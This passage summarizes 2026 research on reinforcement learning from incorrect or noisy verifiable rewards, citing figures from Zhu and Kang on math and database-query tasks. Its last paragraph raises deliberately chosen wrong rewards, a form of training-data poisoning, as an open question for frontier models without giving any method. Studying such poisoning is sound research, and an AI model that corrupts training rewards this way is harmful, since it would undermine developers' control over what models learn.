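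Researchers disagree about how much wrong rewards matter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the optimistic side and cites evidence that Qwen models can learn even from incorrect rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier claims that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong annotations as from clean ones. They rechecked the supposedly wrong data and found that it contained correct answers. Training on truly incorrect annotations gave results 8–10% worse on mathematics than training on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

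These losses are relative to a model trained on clean data, so they may partly reflect missed improvement rather than damage to existing skills. Zhu and Kang studied incorrect annotations and human mistakes, not errors that an attacker selected to do the most harm. The controlled tests in *Rate or Fate?* used a model with 3 billion parameters. It is still unknown how a small number of deliberately chosen wrong rewards would affect the general ability of a current frontier model.
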